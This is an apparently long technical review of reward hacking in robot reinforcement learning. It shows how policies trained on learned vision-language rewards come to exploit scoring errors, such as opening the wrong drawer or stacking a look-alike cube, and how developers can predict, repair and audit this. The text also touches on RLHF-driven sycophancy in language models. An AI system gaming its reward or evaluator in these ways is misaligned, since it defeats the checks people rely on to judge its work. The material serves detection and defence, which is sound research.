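### The same policies on a real robot

Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training. The real chest matched the simulated one in size, position and initial drawer openings. Each condition had 120 trials, and the trained policies came from three runs per reward.

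| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The 6.7-point increase in success is less certain, because it could be due to chance in this many trials.

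These experiments cover two tasks, drawer opening and cube stacking, with at most eight runs per reward. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. In the restricted experiments, where training only chose among 24 fixed inputs, wrong-object failures clearly rose in just 11 of the 20 runs. On the drawer task, they rose in all five runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that scores how well an image matches the instruction.

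### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

Before training a policy, a developer normally tests whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

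That figure combines two very different comparisons. Let $A_W$ be the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, and $A_N$ the AUROC for successes against all other failures. If wrong-object failures make up a share λ of all failures, then

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N.$$

This is exact, because picking a failure at random gives a wrong-object failure with probability λ. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. With the measured values,

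$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

Robometer was therefore good at recognising attempts that had achieved little, but barely better than guessing at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. Its overall AUROC mostly reflected the first ability, because 83% of the failures were of that easier kind. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

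Something close to that happened with the second starting policy. Across nearly 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but only 0.372 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. A randomly chosen wrong-object failure therefore usually scored higher than a randomly chosen success. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

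### The right action on the wrong object

To test whether the word "middle" affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts after changing only the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer scored almost every attempt near zero, so its scores did depend on the type of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, it incorrectly scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than attempts that opened the top drawer (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

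This seems to conflict with the original Robometer experiments. While training a real robot to move a bowl, Liang and colleagues counted 45 false positives from RoboReward and none from Robometer. The results probably differ because a bowl is easier to tell from the other things in a dish rack, whereas the drawers in a chest differ mainly in position.

The stacking task supports this explanation, because Robometer gave the wrong cube lower scores when its colour was clearly different from the target's. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. When the robot stacked a blue decoy, Robometer's average score was 0.12 or 0.17, depending on where the cube had started. When it stacked a decoy in almost the same red as the target, the average was 0.52 or 0.67.

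Other reward models also have trouble telling whether the robot handled the right object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead and left the onion on the table. The correct grade was 1 out of 5, but the smaller RoboReward model gave it a 4 and the larger one a 5. In a broader test, *RoboValue* changed one part of an instruction at a time and checked whether the original instruction scored higher than the altered one. Almost all the vision-language models, including recent general-purpose ones, repeatedly made errors when the object was changed.

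Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions from different tasks, presumably often in different scenes. A model can learn to reject many of these pairs without learning which of two similar objects an instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Why training increases both outcomes

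Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and its many other failures only about 0.18. The policy can therefore raise its average score almost as much by replacing those other failures with wrong-object failures as by replacing them with successes.

The mathematics of a KL penalty makes this precise. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Let $r(\tau)$ be the score of a rollout τ, and define a new distribution over rollouts,

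$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Rewriting the training objective in terms of this distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which multiplies the probability of each rollout by an exponential function of its score. Adding up the rollouts of one type *c*, such as wrong-object failures, gives its new share:

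$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{Z}.$$

When optimisation is weak, β is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The new share is then approximately

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score of that type and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. It doesn't have to score above success.

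Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived the same condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) to explain why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs. Luo and colleagues applied the condition to robots and used it to make predictions before training.

The overall average score for the drawer task was 0.32. The table shows the formula's results with β = 0.5, assuming every attempt had the average score for its type. The last column gives the measured shares after the five Robometer runs.

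| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

The close match depends partly on the choice of β, but no positive β would make wrong-object failures rarer under weak optimisation, because the other failures score so low. If those other failures had averaged 0.63 instead of 0.18, wrong-object failures would have scored below the overall average, and the same training would have reduced them.

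Moderately stronger optimisation makes things worse in this example. With β = 0.1, the shares become 61% success, 37% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures. The 0.03 difference in average score starts to eliminate the wrong-object failures only when β is very small, and at β = 0.01 they fall to 4%.

Real scores vary within each type, so a real policy may never reach that last stage. Under strong optimisation, the attempts with the highest scores matter most. If those are mainly wrong-object failures, success falls, as it did in two of the restricted drawer runs. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other.

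The formula only approximates full training, and it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. The training algorithm limited how far the policy moved in each update instead of solving this equation, and training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to each attempt's own score, choosing β to match the measured rise in reward. For Robometer, they calculated increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 measured over eight runs. With a different reward, a classifier trained on simulator labels, the formula gave a 33-point rise in success, about twice the measured rise.

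A similar rule applies when a robot picks the best of *N* candidates. Shapira and colleagues show that this selection multiplies a candidate's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where *U* is the share of candidates it outscores (ignoring ties). With *N* = 10, a bad candidate that outscores 90% of the others becomes almost four times as common. With *N* = 50, it becomes rarer than before selection, because the robot usually picks a higher-scoring candidate instead. Bad candidates with the very highest scores keep becoming more common as *N* grows.

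Selecting from more candidates can also make a robot's behaviour worse without lowering its task success. In one of the examples Khattar and colleagues chose to illustrate reward hacking, a robot had to place a banana without breaking a safety constraint. It placed the banana every time, but as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 50, the share of attempts that broke the constraint went from 40% to 80%.

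### Testing the rule on cube stacking

On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome, so its score should be compared with the overall average. On the stacking task, the score for stacking the wrong object should be compared with the score for a correct stack, because the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. It had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. If such a policy learns to prefer one position, it stacks the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong-object stacks should therefore increase only if they score higher than correct ones.

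Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, even with the same cube. So before training, the researchers made opposite predictions for the two arrangements with the near-red decoy.

| Position of the target | Correct stacks, average score | Wrong stacks, average score | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
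| Second | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position again, but half of the training attempts used the blue decoy. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, so the first position had the higher average score across the two decoys. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to 0%. Adding attempts with an easily recognised decoy prevented the policy from exploiting the difficult one.

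The first arrangement is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because swapping two cubes reversed the result. If Robometer were simply too inaccurate to train on, we would not expect it to teach the task well in two arrangements and badly in the third. But the conditions were unusually favourable for this test, because the policy had learned from demonstrations to stack either cube, and few trained robots choose so consistently by position.

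### A check before training

A developer can make the same comparison before training starts. They run the starting policy for one batch of attempts (120 to 512 in these studies), label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

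Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. It predicted an increase in wrong-object failures in five, and in each of these the learned reward produced more such failures than the control reward did. In the other four, the learned reward produced no more than the control. The researchers made all the predictions before training except the two for Robometer on the drawer task, which used different starting policies. All nine predictions were correct, but they are not independent tests because they come from only three starting policies.

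The check also works on real video. Robometer scored the real robot's trials before fine-tuning. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, higher than the averages for real successes (0.34) and for all trials (0.10). No policy trained on the physical robot, so this doesn't test what real-world training would have done.

The developer has to choose the right comparison, because the choice can change the prediction. In the stacking arrangement with the target in the second position, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Under the drawer rule, the developer would have predicted more wrong stacks, but training eliminated them. The researchers knew which comparison to use because they had already studied how the policy chose between cubes.

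The check needs outcome labels from a simulator or a person, and the label categories have to include the failure being checked for. If nobody thinks to label attempts that damage the drawer, the check can't flag them. It also can't measure a failure that the starting policy never produces.

A flag also doesn't show how soon the problem will become serious. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone can't determine when reward hacking sets in, because the same policy can start exploiting a reward much earlier under one training setup than another. A policy that already hacks the reward more often can even take longer before hacking dominates. The check is consistent with this because it also uses the reward model's scores and predicts only the direction of change.

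### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward, the reward has to change, because gentler training only delays the problem. One option is to train a success classifier for the task. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained a simple one on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Starting from the second policy, training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score worked about as well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

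Their other repair needs no outcome labels. It removes the score that the robot earns by moving an object the instruction doesn't name:

1. The simulator saves the positions of everything at the eight moments that Robometer will score.
2. After the attempt, the software returns every unnamed object to its starting position in those saved scenes. The robot and the named object stay where they were.
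3. The simulator draws the eight images again, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction.

If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed, which Robometer can detect as a failure. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, at 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that they would not increase.

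Training confirmed this. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as in the control runs. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score.

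Simpler repairs failed. Redrawing the images without returning the objects did not fix the problem, so the improvement did not come from the redrawing itself. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm was far too strict, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with that rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

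Redrawing the scene removes the reward for opening the upper drawer but adds no penalty for it. A robot that opens both drawers still gets full credit because the new images hide the open upper drawer. The method would also cause problems if the robot had to move an unnamed object to do its job. If it pushed a plate aside to make room for a cup, the redrawn scene could show the plate and the cup in the same place.

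The larger limitation is that the method needs a simulator that stores the position of every object. In both tasks, such a simulator could already measure success directly, and training on that measurement worked at least about as well. The repair would be more useful for a task like folding a shirt, where a simulator tracks the position of everything but a rule for a good fold is hard to write.

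## How can exploitation be detected when the true outcome is not measured automatically?

Developers can detect exploitation by checking some rollouts with a measure that played no part in training. Usually a person watches videos of the rollouts, though a sensor or a different model can help. In the earlier example, a policy learned to rest its gripper on the handle of a closed drawer. If the classifier that rewarded the policy also scores the test attempts, the reported success rate can be very high while the drawer stays shut. Running more tests doesn't help, because the classifier makes the same mistake in each of them.

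### Watching the highest-scoring rollouts

The quickest check is to sort the rollouts by score and watch the top 20 or so. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the scoring errors it exploits should appear mostly in those rollouts. In one part of the drawer study, the robot opened the wrong drawer in most of the highest-scoring attempts, which a reviewer would have noticed within minutes. Singh and colleagues apply the same idea during training with their yes-or-no questions. The reviewer should judge each video before seeing its score, since a high score can make a doubtful grasp look convincing.

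Reviewing the 20 rollouts the classifier scores highest doesn't show how common exploitation is, because those rollouts aren't typical. It also misses false positives with middling scores and real successes that the classifier rejects. If hundreds of rollouts score almost exactly 1, their order means little, and the top 20 are close to a random sample of that group.

Checking a classifier's verdicts by hand can take little time. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tests policies on real robots around the clock and reports the first and last frames of each trial beside the classifier's verdict. They estimate that a person can review 50 trials in one to two minutes. At about two seconds per trial, a person could spot an eggplant outside a sink but would probably miss a part that is 2 mm short of fully inserted.

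Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labelled 200 public robot videos and could not tell for 65 of them. An audit should count such videos separately, because treating them as successes would hide rollouts in which a policy has learned to block the camera.

### How many rollouts to review

A random sample of accepted rollouts shows how often the classifier's "success" is wrong. If a share *q* of accepted rollouts are false and a person reviews *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one is

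$$P = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 10%, 29 reviews give 95.3% and 28 give 94.8%, so 29 is the smallest sample that reaches 95%. Rarer failures need much larger samples:

| False share of accepted rollouts | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |

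For small *q*, the required sample size is close to 3/*q*, assuming the reviewer recognises every false success. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, a 10% share of false successes is effectively 8%, and the sample must increase from 29 to 36.

If an audit finds no false successes in 29 reviews, their true share could still be as high as about 10%. An audit that does find some gives only a rough estimate. Three false successes in 50 reviews suggest a share of 6%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1% to 17%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes this interval as a common choice for success rates.

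When false acceptances are clustered, the chance of finding them depends on how the reviewer picks the videos. Suppose a robot completes 20 sessions with 50 accepted rollouts each, and someone knocks the camera before two of them, making every acceptance in those two sessions false. The overall share of false acceptances is still 10%. A random sample of 29 videos from all 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including a false acceptance, but 29 videos from one randomly chosen session have only a 10% chance. Reviewing one video from each session is certain to find the problem and takes only 20 reviews.

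False successes can also cluster by task. If they make up 10% of accepted rollouts in one of ten tasks and none in the others, the overall share is 1%, assuming each task has the same number of accepted rollouts. In that case, 29 reviews spread over all the tasks have only a 25% chance of finding a false success. A 95% chance of finding one in the affected task takes 29 reviews per task, or 290 in all. This is about as many as a 1% share would need without clustering, but the reviewer also learns which task has the false successes.

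The false share can also change during training, so an audit of the first checkpoint may not apply to the last. Reviewing 29 accepted rollouts in each of the drawer study's 40 rounds would mean 1,160 reviews per run, which would take just over three hours, compared with 14 hours for labelling everything.

### Adding a different measure

A second measure helps detect exploitation to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. For example, a second camera can show that a gripper isn't holding an object, even though it appears to be from the front. A second camera won't help if the reward model confuses the middle drawer with the top one, since that error doesn't depend on the viewpoint.

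Physical sensors differ more from a camera-based reward. The gap between the gripper's fingers shows whether they have closed on nothing, and a switch at the back of a drawer shows whether the drawer has moved. Each still measures something narrower than the task. For example, the finger gap can't show whether the gripper holds an onion or an egg. Sensors take time to install, but a developer can fit them to one test robot and use it to check policies that will run elsewhere without them.

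Another vision-language model (VLM) can judge outcomes without any installation, but its error rate can be high. *OSCAR* (2026) compared a VLM judge with human labels on 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes. The judge matched the human labels on 78 clips, rejecting 90% of the failures but accepting only 66% of the successes.

Suppose a developer runs that judge on 1,000 rollouts that the training classifier has accepted, 100 of which are false successes. If the judge's errors are independent of the classifier's, it flags 90 of the false successes and 306 of the real ones. About 23% of the flagged rollouts are then false successes, compared with 10% of the full set, so a reviewer who watches only the flagged rollouts finds errors more than twice as fast. The 604 unflagged rollouts contain only 10 false successes.

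Models that learned from similar data may not make errors independently. Chen fine-tuned RoboJev, a success judge, partly on videos that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had both given the same label with high confidence. He discarded videos where a Claude Opus 5.5 label was available and disagreed. He warns that this filter may leave in mistakes that all the models share. Agreement between RoboJev and GPT-6 Astra is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

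These judges also get worse on unfamiliar robots. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar labs or robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The comparison between judges is not quite fair, because RoboJev received ten frames plus any final views from other cameras, while the general-purpose models received four frames. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev. The drop from the first column to the second is the more useful result. RoboJev's stated probabilities also became less reliable, as their average distance from the actual success rate rose from 3 to 15 percentage points. A developer with a new robot therefore needs some labels from their own setup before choosing a threshold.

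Any measure used to detect exploitation has to stay out of the reward. If the developer trains on the average of two judges, the policy can learn to produce views that mislead both, and the check becomes much less useful.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble check trains several classifiers, for example from different random starting weights, and flags rollouts on which their scores differ. It can run on every rollout without a person, using roughly the compute needed to run all the classifiers. Disagreement tends to be high for images unlike the training data, where the starting weights have more influence on the scores.

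Checking for disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers misses errors that they all share, such as those caused by a gap in their common training photographs. If the policy trains on the ensemble's average, these errors earn the highest reward, so the errors that remain after training are the ones the check can't detect. Training on one classifier and using the others only for monitoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

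Different models give more varied ratings. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three open VLMs rate the same robot videos and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Even the two models that agreed most reached only moderate agreement, and the researchers used their consensus to calculate success rates. Consensus is reasonable for a summary figure, but the videos on which the models disagree are more useful for an audit, because a person can watch them.

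Asking one model several times is a weaker check. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts from the same VLM. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the VLM is wrong because the gripper hides the can, all five verdicts are likely to be wrong.

### Tests for unfamiliar states

A novelty test compares new rollouts with a collection of ordinary ones and flags those that look unusual. One common version trains a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary rollouts, then flags new ones that it reconstructs badly. The test needs no outcome labels and takes little compute.

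*AutoEval* includes a simpler version. For some scenes, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier to output "invalid" as well as success or failure, using examples such as an object out of the robot's reach. When the classifier outputs "invalid", the system calls a person. This handles problems that the developers anticipated.

A novelty test can't distinguish a clever solution from an exploit, since both are new. It also misses exploits that look ordinary. The robot in the drawer study sometimes opened the wrong drawer before any training on Robometer, so videos of that failure would have been in the collection of normal behaviour. Training made the failure more common, but a test on single rollouts isn't designed to detect a change in frequency.

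*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) compared novelty tests with detectors built for reward hacking. The study used 5 reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 environments, which included Atari games and simulated movement tasks but no physical robots. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3% of them to be hacking. The researchers combined six detectors, each aimed at a different kind of hacking. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged episodes that are hacking, and *recall*, the share of hacking episodes that the method flags.

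| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Six detectors combined | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Three standard novelty tests | 69–72% | 62–67% |
| Threshold on a reward ratio | 42.3% | 65.1% |

In 1,000 episodes with the same share of hacking, the combined method would flag about 222. Of those, 48 would be false alarms, and the method would miss 39 of the 213 real cases. Precision falls as hacking becomes rarer. If only 2% of episodes were hacking and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

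The larger difficulty for robotics is that the framework requires a well-defined true objective, and one of its main techniques tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. On a physical robot, the true reward is usually unavailable. The detectors could still run on the small share of rollouts that people have labelled, but the published precision and recall don't show how well they would work with so few labels.

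### Tracking the gap during training

A developer can also randomly sample rollouts at regular checkpoints, have a person label them, and plot the success rate beside the average reward. If the reward keeps rising while labelled success stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward signal. Schroeder and colleagues made this kind of plot for SOLE-R1, comparing perceived and true success, but they had measured outcomes for every task.

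Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, define three measures for the gap. They studied models that answer questions about images, not robots. Their "oracle", the judge that stands in for the truth, was itself a large VLM. Two of the measures compare the model after reinforcement learning (RL) with the same model before it:

- The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's outputs that the oracle labels as hacking.
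- The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counted only among cases where the trained model's output earns more reward than the original model's output did.
- The *reward-oracle gap* is the average change in the oracle's quality score, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_{\text{RL},i}-s_{\text{before},i})$, on a scale from 0 to 10.

A negative reward-oracle gap means that quality fell. Because the gap is calculated without the reward, it points to hacking only if the reward rose over the same period. With a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusing to answer, a 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose while its gap fell to −0.98 and its hacking rate reached 42.6%.

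In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so hacking was more common where the reward had gone up. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created failures. The measure supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because the original model may have already failed on the same question in a way that earned less reward.

A developer needs more than one of these numbers. In the drawer study, the reward-oracle gap would have shown no problem if success were the quality score, but a hacking rate that counted wrong-object failures would have risen from 14% to 25%.

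Small samples make these comparisons noisy. If success falls from 30% to 20% between two checkpoints, a standard test needs about 290 labelled rollouts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A developer who repeats a standard test after every batch will also get more false alarms than the stated error rate suggests. Sequential tests account for repeated checks and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its sequential test needed up to 70% fewer rollouts to compare robot policies than tests with a fixed sample size.

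The classifier's own verdicts can make the labels go further. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects many simulated outcomes with a few real ones, and the same formula works when the cheap outcome comes from a classifier. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier accepts rollout *i*, and $Y_i$ be 1 if a person does. With *N* rollouts, *n* of them reviewed at random, the corrected success rate is

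$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the classifier accepts 700 of 1,000 rollouts. A person reviews a random sample of 100 and finds 14 accepted failures and 4 rejected successes. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated success rate from 70% to 60%, with a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. The 100 labels alone would give a margin of about 10 points, so this classifier adds little. If the reviewer had found only 3 accepted failures and 1 rejected success, the margin would have been about 5 points. The sample has to be drawn from all rollouts, including rejected ones, and not just from the highest-scoring ones.

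How often to check depends on how quickly exploitation can develop. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained a VLM to answer questions about videos and tested it throughout training by shuffling the frames. An answer that stays the same after shuffling suggests that the model ignored the order of events. The share of unchanged answers stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then rose to 91% within roughly a dozen steps. Adding a penalty for such answers before the rise lowered the share to 60%, but adding it afterwards left the share between 78% and 88%. The study covers one model and no robots, so the exact timing won't carry over. Still, a check every 50 steps would have found the shortcut only after it had become hard to remove.

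### Do automatic scores of real robots agree with people?

*AutoEval* automates the whole test. A policy attempts the task, a VLM fine-tuned on about 1,000 images judges from the final image whether it succeeded, and another policy puts the objects back. One station ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours, and a person had to intervene three times.

Zhou and colleagues compared the automatic results with human evaluations for six policies on five tasks. The correlation between the two sets of success rates averaged 0.942 across tasks. Adding up the five tasks gives these totals, out of 250 attempts per policy:

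| Policy | Successes, automatic | Successes, human |
|---|---|---|
| Open π0 | 141 | 126 |
| MiniVLA | 128 | 127 |
| OpenVLA | 100 | 99 |
| SuSIE | 28 | 25 |
| Octo | 10 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1 | 0 |

The two rankings differ only at the top, where Open π0 leads in the automatic results and MiniVLA leads by one success in the human results. Among the 30 combinations of policy and task, the automatic count was higher than the human count in 10 and lower in 2. The largest difference was in folding a cloth, where the automatic system counted 12 successes out of 50 for Open π0 and people counted 3. The higher count moved Open π0 from fourth place to second on that task. The paper describes separate attempts for each kind of evaluation, so chance may explain some of the differences.

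A review of 50 attempts to put an eggplant in a sink found that the classifier gave three false positives, all linked to failed resets. The eggplant was presumably still in the sink from the previous attempt, and the classifier uses only the final image. Du and colleagues' rule also requires the first clip to show an unfinished task, so it should catch this error.

It is easier for a judge to correlate well with real success rates across policies than to judge single rollouts accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) generated videos of six policies with a world model, had GPT-5 judge them, and found that its verdicts had a correlation of 0.983 with the policies' real success rates. But VLM judges often misjudge individual videos. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the simulator outcomes for 81.6% of 256 clips.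 The judge in *OSCAR* agreed with human labels slightly less often.

Both results can be true because steady errors don't disturb a ranking. If a policy really succeeds with probability *p*, a judge with *OSCAR*'s error rates reports

$$0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56\,p.$$

True success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% become 21%, 38% and 55%. These values are wrong, but they correlate perfectly with the true rates because the relationship is linear.

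That stops being true for a policy trained against the judge. Suppose such a policy still succeeds 20% of the time but has learned to fail in ways that the judge accepts 50% of the time instead of 10%. Its reported success rate is 0.66 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80, or 53%. A policy that had not trained against the judge would need a true success rate of 77% to get the same reported rate.

*AutoEval*'s correlation doesn't cover this case, because the six policies were public models and Zhou and colleagues don't describe any of them as having trained on the system's classifier. Chen has built a way to use RoboJev as a reward but hasn't yet measured what policies learn from it. *World-Gymnast* comes closer to a useful test. It fine-tunes a policy by reinforcement learning in a world model, then evaluates it in generated video with a VLM judge and on *AutoEval*'s real robots with a different classifier.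 A policy that had learned to exploit the generated video should do worse on the real robots, though no human judges the results in either setting.

Human evaluation avoids the shared classifier. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities chose their own tasks, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded a progress score, a preference and a reason. The study collected 612 comparisons and 4,284 rollouts, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Atreya and colleagues note that Goodhart's law also applies to their ranking, though they thought in 2025 that robot policies were still too weak for exploitation to be likely.

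Newer systems automate more of the evaluation process. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) plans how to put the objects back after a long task fails at any point, and notes that rigorous tests still rely on people to judge the outcome. *ScaleEvals* (2026) lets robots continue without resets, inside barriers that keep the objects within reach. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a VLM to compare rollouts in a calibrated simulator and reports agreement with human preferences.

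A developer who wants to keep using one classifier for both training and evaluation can test it on rollouts that a person has judged to be failures, 100 from before training and 100 from after. If the classifier accepts 10 of the first group and 50 of the second as successes, its reported success rates for the two policies are no longer comparable. If each video takes ten seconds to label and half the rollouts fail, the labelling takes a little over an hour.
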